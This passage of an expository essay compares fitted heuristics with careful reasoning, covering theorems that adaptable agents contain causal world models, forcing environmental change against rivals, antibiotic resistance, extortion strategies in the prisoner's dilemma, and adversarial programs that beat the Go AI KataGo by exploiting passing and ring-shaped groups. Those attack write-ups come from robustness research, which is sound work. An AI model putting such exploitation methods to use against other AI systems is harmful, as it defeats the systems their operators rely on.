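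The share of correct choices dropped noticeably at round 31, after a change that participants could not see, and then began to rise. Before the change, participants chose correctly 84 per cent of the time in games where the averaging rule worked and neither side was always better. In the last 60 rounds, they chose correctly only 48 per cent of the time when the rule recommended the wrong side, and 69 per cent when the two averages were equal.

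People learned from others' choices. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to choose correctly in a new game if their own past partners had revealed the necessary preferences. When they also had to assume that preferences were consistent, the increase was about 5 points, but the evidence was weak. Having played the same game before also added 5 points. Participants could see what happened in other pairs, but this information had no detectable effect.

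Participants who reported fewer autism-related traits on a questionnaire were better at drawing the indirect conclusions, although all the scores were within the normal range. Kimbrough and colleagues take this as evidence that learning other players' preferences in games is related to understanding other minds. The results also show that people recover more slowly than the theory allows. The sophisticated players in the model use everything they have seen, but most participants used only part of what they had seen.

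### What adaptable agents must have learned

Robalino and Robson showed that one kind of knowledge helps when situations are new. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent can adapt to many changes only if it learns what causes what.

Someone who carries an umbrella whenever a barometer reads low will do well, because a low reading usually comes before rain. If the needle sticks at a low reading, this person will carry the umbrella on dry days too. Someone who knows that air pressure affects both the needle and the weather may have done equally well until then, but can ignore the needle once they hear that it is stuck.

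The proof reconstructs an agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose an agent carries an umbrella only if the chance of getting wet without one is above 50 per cent, and the chance of rain is normally 80 per cent. We tell the agent that with probability q, someone will put up a canopy that keeps its whole route dry. The chance of getting wet is now 80 per cent × (1 − q), which falls below 50 per cent when q passes 37.5 per cent. If the agent stops carrying its umbrella at that point, we can work backwards to the original chance of 80 per cent. Testing enough mixtures of changes can reveal the other probabilities and which variables affect which.

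Richens and Everitt measure performance by regret, which is how much less an agent earns than the best possible policy would. They prove, under several assumptions, that if an agent has no regret after any of a large set of changes, its choices contain a complete causal model of everything that affects its payoff. If the agent has a little regret, the model is approximate, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the regret.

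- **The agent's decision does not affect the relevant part of the environment.** Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to decisions that do affect the environment.
- **The agent knows what has changed.** Adapting to an unknown change is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge.
- **The agent can handle a very wide range of changes.** These include fixing or shifting the value of any variable in the environment, and random mixtures of such changes.
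- **The best decision depends on the environment.** If one action were always best, an agent could adapt without knowing anything. The proof also excludes rare environments whose numbers happen to hide a causal link.

They also proved the reverse, that an agent with a good causal model has enough information to find a low-regret policy. But an agent that faces only a few kinds of change may need only part of the model, and one using a fitted rule in a stable environment may need none of it. This is consistent with both halves of the claim about heuristics. A mind can save resources by not learning how its environment works, but it then lacks knowledge it would need after some changes.

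*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that pursue many different goals. A world model here is an estimate of the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and that the agent can observe them fully. It also assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time.

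The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is its maximum failure rate compared with an ideal agent. If the true probability of some transition is P, an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose P is 50 per cent and the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible. The error is then at most about 24 percentage points if the agent can handle goals with 11 steps, 7 points with 101 steps, and 2 points with 1,001 steps. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have learned a more accurate model.

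To find these probabilities, the observer has the agent choose between two goals that it cannot achieve together. For example, the agent might choose between opening a stiff door at most three times in ten pushes and opening it at least four times. Its choice shows which result is more likely. The observer can estimate how often the door opens by changing the numbers.

The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent always acts as well as possible, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities. To open a door with its next action, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to open it. A rule for getting immediate results can therefore be excellent without containing a model that would help with longer plans.

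They also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did not meet the theorem's conditions because they failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model when the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents with a narrower range of goals.

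The 2025 theorem is about new goals in an unchanged environment, like new starting points in a maze with fixed walls. Adapting when the walls move is closer to what Richens and Everitt studied in 2024. Richens and colleagues note that this adaptation requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. An agent can pursue many goals if it knows which states tend to follow its actions, even if it doesn't know how variables within the same state affect each other.

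Both theorems show that an observer could extract the model from the agent's behaviour, but they don't imply that the agent consults it by explicit reasoning. A huge table of correct responses would meet their conditions just as well as a planner, so they don't settle the dispute over inner search. Robalino and Robson similarly define their sophisticated players by their behaviour, and note that these players need not have any conscious thoughts about others.

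The theorems also deal only with information, not the resources needed to store and use it. A table of the best choice in each of 160,000 games would take far more memory than a list of 190 preferences, even if it contained no more information about an opponent. With equal resources, a mind that faces many different combinations may have room only for the list, and must then do some reasoning each time it chooses.

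## Changing the environment to defeat a rival

Richens and Everitt's theorem about adaptable agents assumes that the agent knows what has changed. A mind that causes a change already knows what it changed, and it can choose a change that it will handle better than its rival. A mind that is losing a contest may therefore be able to win by replacing the conditions that favour its rival.

A chess player whose opponent has memorised twenty moves of a popular opening can play a slightly weaker move on turn six, after which both players have to think. Like any attempt to beat a heuristic by changing the environment, this tactic works only if five conditions hold.

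1. The rival's lead depends on its fit to present conditions.
2. The other mind can alter those conditions.
3. It adjusts to the new conditions faster than the rival does.
4. The change costs less than the lead it gains.
5. The rival can't copy the tactic or undo the change.

The chess player's odd move fails if the opponent is still the stronger player without a memorised opening, if the move is weak enough to lose the game, or if the opponent has studied odd moves too.

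### What a forced change is worth

In the earlier example with a fitted rule and a reasoner, the rule normally earns 10 points a round to the reasoner's 9. After a change, both earn only 2 a round until they recover, which takes the rule 50 rounds and the reasoner 5. Suppose the reasoner can now force a change by spending 100 points, and does so every 50 rounds. The totals for each 50 rounds are

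reasoner: 9 × 45 + 2 × 5 − 100 = 315

fitted rule: 2 × 50 = 100

The reasoner earns 6.3 points a round and the fitted rule 2.0, compared with 9 and 10 without the forced changes. The changes put the reasoner ahead of its rival but reduce its own earnings. A reasoner that cared only about its own earnings should not force them unless it also gained from the rival's losses, as a shop does when it picks up a struggling competitor's customers.

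Before deducting points for the change, the reasoner earns 415 points in each 50 rounds, so it stays ahead of the rule's 100 as long as the deduction is less than 315. It also has to time the changes well. The table keeps the deduction at 100 points and varies the interval between changes.

| Rounds between forced changes | Reasoner, points per round | Fitted rule, points per round | Reasoner's lead |
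|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.5 | 2.0 | −6.5 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 9.2 | −0.5 |

The lead is largest when the interval between changes equals the time the rival takes to refit its rule. A player who makes the next change sooner loses another 100 points but can't push the rule's earnings below 2 points a round. With a longer interval, the rule recovers and earns its full 10 points a round until the next change. A short contest may need only one change. Over 200 rounds, a single change with at least 50 rounds left turns a 2,000–1,800 defeat into a 1,665–1,600 win.

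The tactic depends heavily on how long the rival takes to refit. If the fitted rule also recovered in 5 rounds, it would earn 460 points in every 50 rounds, while the reasoner would earn 415 even if it lost no points by making changes. The reasoner outscores the rival only if the rival takes more than about 11 rounds to recover, or more than about 23 if each change loses the reasoner 100 points.

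A rival that can restore the old conditions is also hard to beat this way. Suppose a rival using the fitted rule restores them immediately, before either side loses points by adjusting. In each 50 rounds, the reasoner then earns 350 points after subtracting what it spends on its change, and the rival earns 500 minus what it spends on restoring conditions. The rival stays ahead if it spends less than 150 points.

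The rival may also remember how to handle conditions it has met before. If the environment has only four states and the rival's rule already suits one of them, the rival loses 400 points learning each of the other three. After that, if it can recognise each state and switch rules at once, it loses nothing when the state changes. The reasoner therefore needs a large supply of unfamiliar conditions.

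A mind that wants only to hurt its rival may force changes that leave the mind itself worse off than the rival. If each change took 400 points from the reasoner, it would keep 15 points in every 50 rounds, while the rule would keep 100. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes this problem in training AI agents. A common method rewards an adversary only for lowering another agent's payoff. This works in zero-sum games, where one side's loss is the other's gain. In other games, the adversary may learn to play a move that ruins the result for both. The other agent then has no good reply, so it learns nothing useful.

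### Evolved defences and the cognitive niche

The best-known argument that reasoners can win by changing conditions comes from human evolution. John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", an idea Steven Pinker later developed. As *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* summarises it, humans adapt mainly by thinking, so they can live in a wider range of environments than other animals. On this view, "improvisational intelligence" evolved because its many solutions were worth more than the resources it required.

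The defences of other species are fitted rules that natural selection has shaped against particular enemies. A deer that runs from anything that chases it will usually escape a wolf. But hunters can build two long fences that narrow towards a pit and chase the deer between them, so that running away leads it into the trap. If the deer needed 100 generations of 5 years each to evolve a fear of fences (these numbers are invented), the hunters could use the trap for 500 years, and they could invent another in a season. The deer also can't build traps or take down the fences, so all five premises hold.

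A band of hunters with tools and language has much more to work with than a deer, so this case doesn't test minds with equal resources. The hunters also rely on more than reasoning. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* stresses that the human niche depends on cooperation and shared ways of thinking as well. Most hunters learn from other people how to build traps, as manioc processors learned their recipe, which means much of the hunters' advantage comes from stored knowledge.

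People also need time to adjust to the changes they make. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* describes how new cognitive abilities, including those behind tools and language, made it possible for our ancestors to turn the habitats of hunter-gatherers into farmland with villages and then into cities. In the paper's account, organisms that change their habitat then evolve to suit it.

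Antibiotics and pesticides are changes of the same kind, but bacteria and insects often evolve resistance to them quickly. Bacteria can divide in less than an hour in good conditions, while developing another antibiotic takes years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an infection contains a billion bacteria and that one in ten million can survive a new drug. The drug leaves 100 survivors. If they double every hour, there will be a billion again in about 23 hours, nearly all of them resistant.

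As in Rappeport and Nitzan's simulations, the population adapts although no individual learns. Deer adapt slowly through natural selection, but bacteria adapt quickly because their populations are enormous and their generations are short. Bacteria don't reason, so the premise that the reasoner adjusts faster fails for them.

When a rival adjusts faster, the reasoner can still do better by making adaptation harder, so that the rival needs more time. If one bacterium in ten million survives each of two drugs, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in 100 trillion will survive both. An infection of a billion bacteria probably contains none that would, so giving both drugs together may eliminate the infection. If doctors save the second drug until the first has failed, the bacteria will have grown back to a billion, and about 100 of them will survive the second drug too. Farmers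 can similarly slow the spread of resistance by leaving some fields unsprayed, so that insects without resistance survive and breed with the resistant ones.

### Steering Go programs into unfamiliar positions

Experiments with the board game Go test the argument more directly. Two players take turns placing black and white stones, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a very strong Go program, trained its neural network by playing against itself, and it searches through possible moves during a game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo.

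The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights. During training, it played against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from the games. It also used KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would reply to its moves.

The first attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo into passing when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching, after training with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

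They trained another attacker against the corrected program, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The table gives KataGo's search in visits, the number of positions it examined before each move. The attacker used 600 visits.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
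| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, it would need over an hour per move on a good home computer. But for most of the game it usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and often that estimate fell only one move before it lost the ring.

The attacker was a poor Go player that lost even to amateurs. It beat KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo judged badly, which changed the mix of positions KataGo faced but not the rules of Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a strong player almost certain to win.

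These results are good evidence that a mind can gain a decisive advantage by changing conditions with little effort. They are weaker evidence for careful reasoning. KataGo searched far more than the attacker did, and increasing the attacker's search beyond 600 visits didn't help it. The attacker was itself a rule fitted to one opponent. It had found KataGo's weakness during training, when only the attacker could learn about its opponent.

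KataGo also could not adjust, so its refit time was infinite. After its developers added ring positions to a tiny share of its training games, KataGo, using 32 visits per move, won all 50 test games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half the computation of its original training. Its win rate recovered to 47 per cent against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move.

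Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the practice from known ring positions that KataGo's developers had continued. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker to find a weakness, then trained KataGo to defend against it. For the third, they trained a new program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's network type was causing the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

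| Defence | Defender's search per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 version | 512 visits | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

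The rows involve different attackers, so they don't show the effect of search alone. But more search did help the defending program. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research, the attack that won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits won only 27 per cent at 65,536. The attack that won 81 per cent against the program trained in nine rounds won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. That attack used less than 5 per cent as much computation as the program it faced.

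In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained why the defences don't carry over from one attack to the next. Ring-shaped groups are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has little data about them. They also vary in many ways, including their size, the space inside them and the strength of the surrounding stones. An attacker only has to find one combination that KataGo evaluates badly, and many others will remain after KataGo has learned to handle it. This supports the premise that KataGo's lead depends on familiar conditions, and it gives attackers the large supply of unfamiliar ones that the forced-change tactic needs.

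Another attack exploited a common pattern in which a player who gives away two stones can nearly always capture one back. KataGo gave away the two stones, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented the recapture. KataGo's developer thinks it failed to learn this exception because the rule almost never affects the right move.

Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. A program that kept learning between games might therefore adjust with less computation than attackers would need to find new weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. Until someone does, the Go results show only that a rival can exploit a program that has stopped learning, not that it could keep exploiting one that continued to learn.

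A better network might also leave fewer weaknesses. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined two types of network to help a program judge patterns that stretch across the board. On positions from 24 recorded games by the ring attacker, their measure of how likely an attack was to succeed fell from 70 to 24 per cent. The result is promising, but they didn't train a new attacker against their program, and new attackers defeated the other defences.

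An agent with the power to restrict a rival's options can harm it however quickly the rival refits. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied adversaries that could remove some of another agent's available moves in small poker games and other settings. Their advantage over random removal grew with the size of the poker game, from 2.2 times with 50 possible states to 4.8 times with 5,531. More training didn't help the victims recover. A careful reasoner might not have done much better, because reasoning can't bring back a missing option.

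### Extorting a rival that adapts

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player's environment includes how the other player responds. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that use this to control an opponent's incentives. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) explains that some of these strategies can fix the opponent's average payoff, whatever the opponent does. Others, called extortion strategies, fix the relation between the two players' payoffs.

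With the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, an extortioner can enforce the rule

extortioner's average payoff − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average payoff − 1)

so that it gains three points above the mutual-defection payoff for every one the opponent gains. To do this, it needs to remember only the last round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only it did, and 7/26 if only the opponent did. If both defected, it defects again.

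Suppose the opponent always cooperates, and let q be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates too. In the long run,

q = (11/13) × q + (7/26) × (1 − q)

which gives q = 7/11. The opponent earns 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the others, an average of 1.91. The extortioner earns 3 points in those rounds and 5 in the others, an average of 3.73. The table gives the payoffs for three levels of cooperation, assuming that the opponent chooses at random in the middle row.

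| How often the opponent cooperates | Opponent's average payoff | Extortioner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

An opponent that tries different levels of cooperation and keeps whichever scores highest will learn to cooperate all the time. It ends up far behind the extortioner because it has adapted successfully to its incentives. The extortioner never adapts and needs very little computation, although somebody had to work out its probabilities. This reverses the premise that the winner must adjust faster than its rival. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013) concludes that "mindless economic maximization is subject to extortion".

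An opponent that recognises the strategy can refuse to cooperate. If it switches from always cooperating to always defecting, it loses 0.91 points a round and the extortioner loses 2.73. They then earn the same, so refusing is better if only relative payoff matters. If the opponent also wants to earn more, it can refuse until the extortioner offers better terms, but this works only if the extortioner can change its strategy. A rival could also start extorting. If both players use the strategy, each earns 1 point, because only those payoffs satisfy the formula in both directions.

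For the same reason, extortioners do badly when they become common. In a population of unconditional cooperators and a few extortioners, where everyone meets everyone else, extortioners spread at first because they earn 3.73 from each cooperator, while cooperators earn 3 from each other. But extortioners earn only 1 from each other, while a cooperator earns 1.91 from an extortioner. The two types do equally well when extortioners make up four ninths of the population, and everyone then averages about 2.5 points, compared with 3 before the extortioners arrived.

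*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies* found that these strategies are not evolutionarily stable and tend to evolve into less coercive ones. The exception is when players using them can recognise each other, since they can then treat each other differently and keep exploiting everyone else. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), extortion also has better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms that live inside it. A host that extorts these organisms doesn't have to play against other hosts.

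In a contest between two minds, as with separate populations, an extortioner need not worry about meeting others like itself. Evolutionary instability is therefore a weak objection to using extortion here. The greater danger is that the rival will recognize the extortion and refuse to give in.

### Changing the environment without reasoning

The second half of the claim gives careful reasoning less support because organisms that don't reason also change their environment all the time. Biologists call this niche construction, which *An introduction to niche construction theory* defines as the process by which organisms modify their own and each other's niches. Animals build nests and burrows, and plants create shade and alter the flow of nutrients. *Lifespan Development Seen through Niche Construction Theory* adds that algae and plants even change the chemistry of the atmosphere. The biologist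 Richard Lewontin brought niche construction to prominence by arguing that organisms construct their environments as well as adapting to them, and John Odling-Smee later named it.

Biologists disagree about how much niche construction matters for evolutionary theory. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) brings together an advocate and several sceptics to discuss whether it is an evolutionary process as important as natural selection. For the contest between minds, it matters only that organisms can alter the conditions in which they and others compete.

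*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* notes that niche construction doesn't always help the organism responsible and may affect other species. In the forager simulations described earlier, careful agents improved their surroundings in ways that helped automatic agents. Only a reasoner can try to predict such side effects before making a change, but natural selection or practice may already have removed a heuristic user's harmful habits.

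A heuristic user has more reason to keep conditions stable than to disrupt them. In the rounds example, suppose outside changes come every 100 rounds, so that the user of the fitted rule averages 6.0 points a round and the reasoner about 8.7. If the rule-user can block nine out of ten changes, as a burrow blocks most changes in temperature, its average rises to 9.1, even after giving up half a point per round to do so. That beats the reasoner, even if the reasoner benefits from the protection too.

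The rule-user would gain much less from deliberately disrupting the environment. Even if it could force changes that already suited its rule, the reasoner would lose only 35 points from each one because it recovers so quickly. The rule-user would increase its lead only if forcing a change took fewer than 35 points from its own score.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, had some success against KataGo by making a game more familiar. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he had spent months studying the program and won their series 2–1. He was given a two-stone head start, so he began the deciding game with an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning. The series doesn't show that he could beat KataGo on equal terms, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently even with the head start.

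International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin lost the first game after struggling to answer an unfamiliar move. In the second, he steered play into a long opening sequence that professionals have studied since 2016. It settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves and reduced the variations KataGo could create later. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes the same sequence but reports that KataGo started it, so Shin may only have gone along with it. Either way, he could play that part largely from memory and had less left to work out against an opponent that calculates much faster.
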